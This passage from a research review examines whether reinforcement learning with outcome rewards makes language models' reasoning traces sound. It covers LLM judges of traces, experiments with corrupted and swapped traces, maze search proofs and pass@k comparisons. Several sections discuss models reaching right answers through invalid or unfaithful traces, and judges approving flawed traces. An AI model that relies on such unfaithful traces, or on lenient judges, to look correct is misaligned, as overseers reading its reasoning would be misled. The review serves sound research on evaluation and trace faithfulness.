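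One of the base model's lucky solutions shows what the metric filters out. Someone colours each vertex of a regular octagon red or blue at random, and the problem asks for the probability that some rotation moves every blue vertex to a place that was red. The model counted the colourings that work, according to the number of blue vertices:

| Blue vertices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
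| Model's count | 1 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 46 | 115 |
| Correct count | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 22 | 115 |

The model had subtracted colourings with adjacent blue vertices, although these can satisfy the condition. The errors of −8, −16 and +24 cancel, so it reached the correct probability of 115/256. Such an exact cancellation may mean the model had seen the answer before. It may also be luck, since Wen and colleagues were searching a very large number of attempts for correct answers with flawed reasoning.

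The trained model had less of an advantage on the other tests. On MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets of competition problems, the gap was small. Wen and colleagues suggest that the base model could already solve these problems or had seen them in training. They found no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and free-form answers. They attribute this to the training set, which had only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. That is reasonable, but the evidence for better traces still comes from two contests of 30 problems each and one pair of models.

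They also repeated the DAPO training to see when the traces improved. Their run took more than two weeks on 32 processors and reached about 44% on the 2024 AIME, below the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. Consistent with the theorem, the share of right answers that had sound traces rose from the start, and CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME improved within the first 20 training steps, each made up of 16 parameter updates.

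The later part of the training run fits this reply less well. Wen and colleagues called a training question easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its correct answers still had flawed traces. On the hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the soundness of the traces.

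The formulas may explain why progress slows. Suppose 70% of a model's traces are sound, and it answers correctly every time with a sound trace and 98% of the time with an unsound one. Its success rate is then 99.4%. In about nine out of ten groups of 16 attempts, every answer is right, so the model learns nothing from the question even though 30% of its traces are still unsound.

### The judge behind the metric

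There were too many traces to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as the judge. It has 8 billion parameters, a quarter as many as the models whose traces it judged. They instructed it to look for calculation errors, logical errors, conceptual errors and missing steps, and to end with a yes or no. It judged each trace three times, and they reported results for traces it approved at least once, at least twice, and all three times.

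They argue that repeated judgments reduce mistakes, because a judge that wrongly approves a flawed trace with probability *p* will do so three times in a row with probability *p*³. This assumes the three judgments are independent. If the judge can't follow a certain kind of argument, it will probably miss the error every time.

In the final version, Wen and colleagues also describe checking some verdicts themselves, on problems for which a model had a few right answers and the judge had rejected all of them. This check can catch wrongful rejections but not wrongful approvals. Wrongful rejections matter more for comparing the two models, because if the judge had approved everything, CoT-Pass@K would equal pass@k, and the base model would have scored higher at large K. The trained model's lead therefore depends on whether the judge was right to reject the base model's correct answers, and the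 printed examples do contain real errors. To support the claim that the trained model "consistently produces rigorous reasoning chains", they would need to check for flawed traces that the judge approved.

Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, supplied one. They took 720 correct solutions by two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and made four damaged copies of each with simple text edits. They gave all the versions to Wen and colleagues' judge and two larger ones, with almost the same instructions. The figures are the percentages that each judge approved by majority:

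| Version of the solution | 8B judge | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 90 | 98 | 93 |
| One number changed in the middle | 92 | 98 | 93 |
| Last quarter of the trace deleted | 87 | 92 | 85 |
| Only the final answer changed | 71 | 34 | 18 |
| Right answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 62 | 54 | 25 |

Changing a number in the middle of the trace had no noticeable effect on any judge's verdicts, even in the school-level problems with the shortest solutions. The two larger judges often caught a wrong final answer, but they approved it more readily when the same wrong number also ran through the trace. Their verdicts seem to have depended mostly on whether the trace and the answer agreed. The 8B judge approved most wrong answers either way. Approving wrong answers doesn't directly distort CoT-Pass@K, since a program has already removed them, but it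 suggests that the judge doesn't read closely.

The edits were mild, however. Changing one number in a trace of 12,000 or more tokens may leave the rest of the argument intact, and a lenient reader could take the change for a typo. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the changed number. A judge that misses such a slip may still detect that a model has counted octagons by the wrong rule.

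Their other results suggest that it often does. Wen and colleagues' base model belongs to the Qwen2.5 family. When models in that family gave right answers, the judge Qwen3.6 approved only 62% of the traces. Their CoT-Pass@64 was about 20 points below their pass@64, averaged over four competition tests, and four judges agreed on this to within two points. It is hard to see why all four would reject so many good traces, even if they all miss the same errors. For newer models, Qwen3.6 approved 95% of the traces behind right answers, and the gap between the two metrics was only 4 points. Either the newer models reason better or they write flawed traces that the judges can't fault, and CoT-Pass@K can't distinguish these cases.

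Taşaltı and colleagues did not retest DAPO-Qwen-32B, so Wen and colleagues' main comparison is still decent evidence that one base model's rare successes on hard problems were often badly reasoned, and that training made well-reasoned successes more common. It is much weaker evidence about how sound the trained model's traces are.

The alternatives also have limits. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) has GPT-4o translate each trace into formal logic and sort its errors into types, which makes the standard more explicit but still relies on a language model. It also counts a question as coherent if at least one right attempt has no errors, so a question with many right attempts passes easily. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) uses no judge, and its metric, Cover@τ, counts a problem as solved only if at least a share τ of the attempts, such as 20% or 80%, are right. This excludes a guess that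 succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but it still counts a shortcut that works nine times out of ten.

### Training that starts from wrong traces

A more direct experiment is to teach a model bad reasoning and see whether training with an outcome reward corrects it. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, using OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They inserted six kinds of errors into correct worked solutions, such as a wrong operator or a forgotten step, and carried each error through to the end. They trained copies of the model to imitate the corrupted solutions, then ran GRPO on the original questions.

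After imitating only corrupted texts, the model averaged 14% accuracy, compared with 44% after imitating correct texts. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. GRPO raised both figures to about 60%. In the worst of 360 corrupted set-ups, the model ended up less than two percentage points below the one that started from correct solutions.

Some of the set-ups paired a wrong trace with the right answer, which an outcome reward doesn't penalize. GRPO restored accuracy in these set-ups too. But Misra and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the model may have corrected its steps or may have learned to reach right answers despite wrong ones. Correction seems more likely, because a model this small probably can't solve most of these problems without usable steps, but someone would have to read the traces to find out.

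Most surprisingly, copies that had imitated only eight very short examples, each with a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69% after GRPO. The model that had started from thousands of correct solutions reached 61%, and GRPO with no examples at all reached 35%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the layout of an answer from the examples and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. Part of the benefit probably comes from layout alone, since their scorer accepted only answers in an exact format and the model without examples often wrote badly formatted text. The size of the differences is also uncertain. Eight short examples with correct sums led to only 61%, and there is no obvious reason why false sums should work better than true ones.

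In the final version of their work, Wen and colleagues also trained models to imitate traces from different stages of reinforcement learning, so that they wouldn't rely on the judge alone. Models that imitated traces from after reinforcement learning did better on new problems, which Wen and colleagues took as a sign of better reasoning. But in Misra and colleagues' imitation stage, a right trace with a wrong answer did more harm than a wrong trace with the right answer, so how well a model does after imitating a set of traces is only a rough measure of whether their steps are sound.

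### Learning to leave dead ends

*Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) proves that in a simple model of search, an outcome reward with a length penalty teaches efficient backtracking, while imitating perfect solutions does not.

They represent a problem as a maze. A path leads from the start to a fork with W branches. Each branch ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. Every branch has K places where L parallel edges connect the same two points. The "language model" walks through the maze one edge at a time, and its next move depends only on the last edge it crossed and the direction it was going. Before training, it chooses at random among the available moves, including turning back, and has no information about which branch holds the target.

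The first form of training is imitation of shortest paths, which are like textbook solutions with no false starts. These paths contain only forward moves, so the model learns to go forward with near certainty and learns nothing about going back. If it enters a wrong branch, it goes straight to the dead end. Each set of parallel edges then makes it hard to return. Once the model has crossed one of these edges backwards, it has L ways to turn round and only one way to continue back, so with L = 5 it continues one time in six. When it turns round, it almost always goes forward to the dead end again.

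The other form of training is reinforcement learning on the model's own walks. A walk earns 1 for reaching the target and loses an amount proportional to its length. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep going in the direction it is facing, whether forward or back. It still enters wrong branches, but it leaves each one without turning round again.

The model trained by reinforcement learning needs a number of steps proportional to WK, while the imitator needs roughly W × L^K, which grows exponentially with K. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 sets of parallel edges per branch and L = 5, the model trained by reinforcement learning needed an average of 900 steps. An imitator in the same maze would need more than 30 billion steps to get out of a single wrong branch.

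A fresh model can also learn to search in time proportional to WK by imitating the walks of a model trained by reinforcement learning, including their wrong turns. A model that imitates shortest paths also improves greatly if a separate program stops it from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction, but it remains slower by a factor of L. Successful attempts with detours can therefore be better teaching material than flawless solutions, which counts against treating every wrong turn in a rewarded attempt as a defect.

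The way the model learns fits the view that training assigns credit to individual steps. In Wei and Kim's derivation, training encourages or discourages each move according to how much it shortens the expected time to the target compared with the other available moves. Early in training, this can discourage backtracking in the middle of a branch, because a model that still turns around at random may be facing backwards on the right branch. Once the model has learned to go forward reliably, training encourages this backtracking instead.

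The proof depends on the length penalty, even though the reward is called an "outcome reward". Every walk continues until it reaches the target and earns the same 1 for success, so only the penalty distinguishes good walks from bad ones. Wei and Kim expect, but don't prove, that a limit on walk length would have the same effect. Such a limit would bring the maze closer to ordinary RLVR, where an attempt that reaches the length limit usually fails. They also assume exact averages rather than averages over small groups of attempts.

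The maze also has no equivalent of a false statement. Every move follows a real edge, so a walk can include detours but not invalid steps. A language model, however, can write a step that doesn't follow and still give the right answer. The proof therefore supports the reply to Karpathy for detours, where his argument was already weakest, but doesn't cover shortcuts that rely on invalid steps.

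## The view that the written steps carry no dependable meaning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University argues that traces help models reach their answers, but that nothing in training makes a trace mean what it appears to mean. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so they see no reason to expect the steps in a trace to be valid. The group presented this argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

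Traces still often read like a person's rough work. The group attributes this to the training text, which is full of people's rough work, and says the model may be imitating what they call "cultural routines". A model trained on thousands of worked solutions containing "let me check that" may write the phrase where a person would, without checking anything. They add that even this accidental readability may fade as companies do more training with outcome rewards.

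Kambhampati and colleagues make a narrower claim than the title suggests. They accept that a trace can have a readable meaning, and say only that it doesn't have to. A sensible passage therefore may not match what the model computed, and it isn't a reason to trust the answer more. They favor checking the answer itself.

They also exclude from the claim the summaries that OpenAI and other companies show in place of the hidden raw trace, since these are explanations written afterwards for the reader. They exclude tool calls too, such as a command to run a program, because these have to mean something to the tool that receives them and may have irreversible effects. They do not object to research into how traces help the model itself.

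A person who says "aha" is reporting a change that has just happened in their head. The group argues that DeepSeek's "aha moment" can't be such a report because a model has no such internal state to change, since the input for its next token differs from the previous input only by the added "aha". The model does compute everything from the text so far, but that includes computing that "aha" was a likely next word, which could have involved detecting an error.

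*State over Tokens* (2025) draws another conclusion from the same fact. If the model computes each token afresh from the text, the trace has to carry the state of any longer computation. The words need not encode that state through their ordinary English meaning, so the paper distinguishes "reasoning tokens" from "reasoning text". On this view, the model could need a trace that misleads its readers.

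### Mazes with checkable traces

No program can reliably check pages of loose English, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, built a setting where every step has an exact meaning. They trained small language models to find a route through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each training example had a maze with a start and a goal, a trace, and a correct route. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm.

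A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell it records *g*, the number of steps from the start, and *h*, an estimate of the distance left that ignores the walls:

$$h = |x - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

The algorithm repeatedly takes the open cell with the smallest *g* + *h*, closes it, and adds its free neighbours to the open list. When it closes the goal, it reads off the route. If the goal is at (5, 5) and the search reaches (2, 3) after four steps, then *g* is 4, *h* is 3 + 2 = 5, and the trace gets the entry "create 2 3 c4 c5". If the search later closes that cell, it adds "close 2 3 c4 c5".

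A program can replay such a trace entry by entry. Valmeekam and colleagues' checker rejects a trace that enters a wall, closes a cell that was not on the open list, never reaches the goal, or leads to a different route from the one the model then gives. A single such error in thousands of tokens makes the whole trace invalid.

The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. They started from random parameters, so they had no human writing to imitate. One model trained on 500,000 "Wilson" mazes, whose corridors form no loops. Another trained on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls, where loops are possible.

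The Wilson model found a correct route in 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7% of those routes had a valid trace. The random-wall model solved 56.2% of new random-wall mazes, and 81.1% of those solutions had a valid trace. Correct routes had valid traces less often on harder problems. In a separate experiment, a model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens produced valid traces for 87.9% of its correct routes on new mazes in that range. It solved only 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8% of those correct routes had valid traces.

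Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the model has picked up the style of A* without its mechanism. That seems right for the harder mazes, but in their results for familiar Wilson mazes, valid traces and correct routes are closely linked. About 78% of attempts had both, and only about 2% had a correct route after an invalid trace. Nearly all the remaining attempts must have had invalid traces, since the checker rejects any trace that doesn't match the route. So when the trace was invalid, the route was correct only about one time in ten. Some mazes may be hard enough to spoil both the trace and the route, but the same pattern would appear if the model relied on its trace.

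### Traces from the wrong maze

For the main experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues kept the mazes and the correct routes but shuffled the traces among them, so that each maze came with the A* search of some other maze. They trained new models on these "swapped" examples. The table gives the percentage of test mazes for which each model found a correct route:

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Depth-first | Cave | Random-wall |
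|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random-wall | Correct | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

(Depth-first mazes have long corridors and few branches, and cave mazes have open chambers and loops.)

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did about as well as the others on corridor mazes and far better on caves and random walls. The random-wall results held up when the researchers changed the initial parameters and when they shuffled the traces differently. If the traces helped these models, it can't have been by getting them to search each maze correctly.

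The model may have learned something else about mazes from the swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues note that these traces, though irrelevant to the mazes they are paired with, keep the right form and some generic information about the domain. Any A* trace shows which cells are neighbours and how distances work on a grid, and a model trained only on routes gets much less of this information. Writing a long trace also gives the model more computation before it outputs a route.

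The researchers then mixed the two kinds of trace in a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy was high when the traces were all correct or all swapped, but it was 65% with a quarter of them swapped, 62% with half and 60% with three quarters. They infer that traces help by being consistent rather than by being correct.

The dip has another possible explanation. A model trained only on correct traces can learn to use what it has written, while one trained only on swapped traces can learn to ignore the details and find the route from the maze itself. With a mixture, the trace is informative on some mazes and useless on others, so neither approach works well. This would produce a dip even if the model trained on correct traces depends on them.

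### What GRPO did to the traces

Valmeekam and colleagues went on to train the same models with GRPO, on 10,000 further mazes of the type each model knew, with a reward that depended on the route and not on the trace. The results on those types of maze, in percent:

| Model | Correct routes, before and after | Valid traces among correct routes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 → 89.6 | 97.1 → 98.2 |
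| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 → 99.5 | 0 → 0 |
| Random-wall, correct traces | 56.2 → 89.1 | 81.1 → 43.4 |
| Random-wall, swapped traces | 89.1 → 98.5 | 0 → 0 |

Accuracy rose in every case. Validity stayed at zero where it had started there, as expected, because GRPO can only reinforce what the model sometimes writes. The model that wrote valid Wilson traces continued to write them. In the mixed models, validity among correct routes rose from 85% to 92% with a quarter of the traces swapped, but fell from 30% to 13% with three quarters swapped.

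The fall in the random-wall model is a problem for Wen and colleagues' theorem. The checker rejects a trace that doesn't match the route, so a valid trace almost guarantees a correct route, and valid traces should have had a positive average advantage throughout. Yet the share of random-wall attempts with both a valid trace and a correct route rose from 46% to 54% by halfway through training, then fell to 39%. Meanwhile, over all the test mazes, the share of traces whose first mistake was closing a cell that was not on the open list grew from 18% to 40%.

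A likely reason is that many of these errors didn't affect the route, so the attempts earned full reward, and reinforcing them also changed how the model wrote its other traces. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave the model a small bonus for randomness, which may have encouraged errors that didn't lower the reward. But this is one training run. They trained a second random-wall model from different initial parameters and list its validity on random-wall mazes as 58.9% before any GRPO, compared with 81.1% for the first. The second model's figures follow the accuracies so closely that they may be percentages of all mazes rather than of correct routes. If they aren't, validity can vary widely by chance alone.

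### Traces as additions to the prompt

If a trace doesn't need to be correct, something else has to explain why it helps. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the model learns to extend its own prompt. Let *T* be a task and *PA* some added text. For many tasks there may be an addition that makes a right answer more likely:

$$P\bigl(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA), T)\bigr) > P\bigl(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T), T)\bigr)$$

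LLM(*x*) is the model's output for the input *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves the task *T*. Training teaches the model a function, *PA* = *f*(*T*, LLM), that produces a helpful addition, *PA*, for each task. The researchers suspect that these additions work by making an unfamiliar problem look more like the training data.

The added text doesn't have to be readable. The group points to jailbreaks, in which attackers add strings that look like nonsense to get a model to break its rules, and to a kind of model that produces vectors with no corresponding words instead of a written trace. The group calls its whole account speculative.

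Some later evidence supports part of this view. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, whose training data included many synthetic traces, 83% of which opened with "Okay". Uninformative openings like this one raised the model's accuracy. Editing the data and retraining changed which openings had this effect, and a new phrase that described no method of reasoning worked about as well. So "Okay" helps because of what followed it in training. But it triggers further text resembling the training traces, and the experiment doesn't show whether the content of that text matters.

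The inequality doesn't settle the question either, because a correct proof is also added text that makes a right answer more likely. The account conflicts with the ordinary view of traces only if one adds the claim that their content is unimportant, and that claim has to be supported by experiments.

### Wrong traces in ordinary language

Early support came from outside the group. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 traces with right answers from one reasoning model and trained another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to imitate them. They then repeated the training with damaged traces. These are average scores on four mathematics tests:

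| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 54.2 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, only the written-up solution left | 49.5 |

Kambhampati and colleagues cite the striking results with false arithmetic, but the results with shuffled traces are evidence against this view. The shuffled traces contain the same steps in a different order, yet most of the benefit of training disappeared. Li and colleagues describe this as structure mattering more than content, but the order of the steps is a large part of what makes them an argument.

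They also measured only final scores, which can't show whether a model trained on false steps writes false steps itself. A model of this size could already do arithmetic before the experiment began. It may have learned from the damaged texts how to lay out a long solution, then filled it with correct sums of its own.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, checked their models' traces. They used questions about a supplied text and gave each question a trace with two parts, the type of question and the fact needed to answer it. In one example, a man worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966, and the question is who else employed him then. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A model trained on deliberately wrong traces misidentified the type of question and cited a job he had held in February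 1959, but then gave the right answer.

Their accuracy figures on three sets of questions, in percent, are mixed:

| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
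| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

The model did better with wrong traces than with correct ones in three of the seven rows, and worse in the other four, including the row for the largest model. In three rows it did best with no trace. It is hard to learn much from a wrong trace doing little damage when no trace is needed.

Models trained on wrong traces sometimes still cited the right facts when tested. On CoTemp, the small models trained on wrong facts cited the right fact in 57% and 74% of cases. On MARCO, they cited it more often than the models trained on correct traces did. The bAbI results are easier to interpret, because the models trained on wrong traces never cited the right facts there and still answered most questions correctly.

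Bhambri and colleagues also ran a chi-squared test on the models trained with wrong traces and found no significant association between correct traces and correct answers. They take this to mean that the two are independent. But failing to find an association doesn't establish that there is none, and we should least expect one in models trained on wrong traces.

### Do the results carry over?

The maze experiments used small models trained on a private code, so an obvious objection is that we may learn little from them about large models trained on human language. Valmeekam and colleagues reply that no one can formally check the traces of a model like DeepSeek-R1, and that studying simple systems has often shown how larger ones work. They also repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained on ordinary text, and wrote the A* traces as English sentences.

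The outcome differs in an important way from their main results, though they describe it as largely consistent with them. On depth-first mazes, Qwen3-8B found the route in 99.3% of cases after training on correct traces, 76.6% after swapped traces and 78.2% after routes alone. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze, and routes alone beat swapped traces on four. Swapped traces did lift the model far above the 1.3% it scored before any maze training, but the correct routes in the same examples can explain that. On all three types of corridor maze, every correct route from the model trained on correct traces came with a valid trace.

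A newer experiment, with Kambhampati among its authors, has a similar outcome. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used computer-generated school problems in which each quantity depends on others in a known way, so that a program can check every step. They trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on longer ones. In the "scrambled" condition, a jumble of the same tokens replaced the first 30% of each trace's sentences. The table gives accuracy in percent:

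| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| Opening 30% scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The 81.7% for swapped traces is similar to the maze result, but it comes mostly from short problems. At 15 operations, the model with swapped traces was right a fifth of the time, and on longer problems it barely beat the roughly 15% that a program would score by always answering zero. It also did slightly worse at every level than the model that wrote no trace, so text from an unrelated problem didn't help here. The model with correct steps got most long calculations right, while the other two failed on them.

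The scrambled traces are better evidence for the group's view. None of them passed the check, but at 15 operations a model with them was three times as accurate as a model without traces. A person could not understand the scrambled text, though it still contained the names and values, and readable steps followed it.

The model trained only on correct traces also produced invalid ones. On problems with 15 operations, nearly all its right answers had valid traces, but at 23 operations, 31.6% had invalid traces. About half of those invalid traces passed every check of grammar and arithmetic, so someone skimming them would probably accept them. The program found the fault only by comparing them with the problem. That comparison is strict, since it rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if the value happens to be the same.

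Puduppully and colleagues also found evidence that models inherit reasonable-looking habits from their training data. The training traces for such models computed only what the question required, and the models' own solutions were short for the same reason. Earlier researchers had taken this as a sign of planning. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that computed everything in the problem, only 40% of its traces at 15 operations were free of unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% when the training traces were short.

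They conclude that the meaning of traces matters for generalization, and they warn against extending results from such small models to the most advanced ones. Their position is more moderate than that of Valmeekam and colleagues, who say in *Beyond Semantics* that correct semantics are unnecessary if the goal is performance. The two experiments probably gave different results because they used different tasks. The maze models found good routes without a valid search, whereas the models in the later experiment could not do long chains of arithmetic without writing out usable steps.

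### Sentences that steer what follows

A model trained on correct traces may still use them, even if another model can learn to do without them. The model trained on swapped traces had to find its routes some other way, because its traces had nothing to do with the maze, but the model trained on correct traces didn't have to. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that they claim only that traces need not have meaning, and that those who read meaning into them should supply the evidence.

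Misra and colleagues offer a little evidence that later steps build on earlier ones. In 601 failed attempts at grade-school problems, they found that early errors typically carried through to the end. But attempts in which the model ignored or corrected its early error would often have ended in the right answer, and so been excluded from this sample.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, intervened in the traces directly. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and chose ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one successful and one failed trace, with an average of 144 sentences. At each sentence *S*, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, where it could write a different sentence *T*. They kept the cases in which *T*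 differed in meaning from *S* and compared the final answers:

$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{KL}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\,\|\,p(A)\,\bigr]$$

*A* is the answer when the sentence stays, and *A′* is the answer when the model replaces it. The measure D_KL is zero if the two distributions of answers are the same and grows as they become more different.

Sentences in which the model made a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, influenced the answer more than sentences in which it recalled facts or did calculations. But when the researchers cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately, calculations influenced the answer most. Both results make sense if the calculations produce the answer but an earlier plan largely determines which calculations the model does.

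Two other methods gave similar results. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text, concentrated on a few sentences, which again tended to be plans and doubts. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy more than disabling randomly chosen heads. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much each later sentence changed. These effects correlated positively with the resampling results in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

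The group regards such work as compatible with its position, since it concerns how traces help the model. That is fair for the modest claim that readable meaning is not guaranteed. The work fits less well with the suggestion that the meaning is a coincidence, because a reader who took the words at face value would also expect a change of plan to matter more than another line of routine algebra. The main results come from only 20 traces by one model, though Bogdan and colleagues also tried their methods on other reasoning models. A sentence can also influence what follows without being true. For example, "Wait, that can't be right" may lead the model to change its approach whether or not it has found a mistake.

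## The view that training only makes existing reasoning more likely

A model trained with outcome rewards gets more answers right than its base model, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it gains no new ability to reason. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when each had hundreds. Yue and colleagues conclude that training only makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already produce.

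### How pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls

For a problem that a model solves with chance *p* per attempt, pass@k is $1 - (1 - p)^k$, and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems. Here is a made-up test with two problems, A and B:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 2% | 0.05% |
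| pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| pass@8 | 55% | 50% |
| pass@256 | 99.7% | 56% |

Training nearly triples pass@1, yet the base model moves ahead at seven attempts, and with 256 it almost certainly solves both problems.

GRPO can cause this without penalising a right answer to B. The base model solves B at least once in only 28% of groups of 16 attempts, so in most rounds B gives no training signal, while every update on A changes parameters that the model also uses for B.

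The test is informative only if the number of attempts is realistic. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, so they set the maximum between 128 and 1,024.

### What the comparison found

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to versions that other teams had trained by GRPO. The base models overtook the trained ones on all six tests, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Chen and colleagues later found that the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B overtook its GRPO-trained version in fewer attempts, between 4 and 8 on MATH-500 and between 8 and 16 on the 2025 AIME.

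Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, on 2,000 problems from a set called Omni-MATH, and tested Qwen2.5-7B at several stages. The figures are percentages:

| Training steps | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
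| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards. On MATH-500, pass@256 was a point higher at step 150 than before training.

They also compared which problems each model solved. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which were among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the model solved 23 before reinforcement learning and 20 after it, and only one of the 20 was a problem it had not solved before.

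The base model, from before reinforcement learning, also caught up on programming problems, where it is very hard to pass a full set of unit tests by guessing. This matters because Wen and colleagues reply that many of a base model's late successes are right answers with bad reasoning.

For contrast, Yue and colleagues tested a distilled model, one trained to imitate traces from DeepSeek-R1. It beat its base model at every number of attempts. They infer that a stronger teacher can supply reasoning patterns the model could not have found by itself.

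### How strong the evidence is

The sampling settings may understate what the trained models can do. At each token, Yue and colleagues let a model choose only among the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. If training has raised one token to 96%, the model never tries any other, so the test can miss rare solutions that the model still gives some probability. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more random, until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still did worse than the base model.

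Yue and colleagues also read the traces behind rare successes in mathematics. On the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved, they found a correct trace for 24 of 25 problems with the base model and 23 of 25 with the trained model. On the 2024 AIME, they found a correct trace in five of six clear cases for the base model and four of six for the trained model.

One of the base-model traces that they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors that cancel. The problem gives the numbers of residents of a town who own a diamond ring, golf clubs, a garden spade and candy hearts, and asks how many own all four. The model's final equation is right, but it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so subtracting one from the other still leads to the correct answer, 73. The trace is unsound by a strict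 standard, but it supports the claim that the base model could use the method.

The same trace shows reflection before any reinforcement learning. After getting a negative number of residents on its first try, the model writes that this is impossible, that there must be an error, and that it will re-evaluate the problem. Yue and colleagues cite three earlier studies that attribute such behaviour to base models, including a 2025 pilot study titled *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. If this is right, DeepSeek's training made the model write "wait" much more often but did not create the habit of rethinking.

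Yue and colleagues' other argument uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For an attempt *y* of T tokens on question *q*,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

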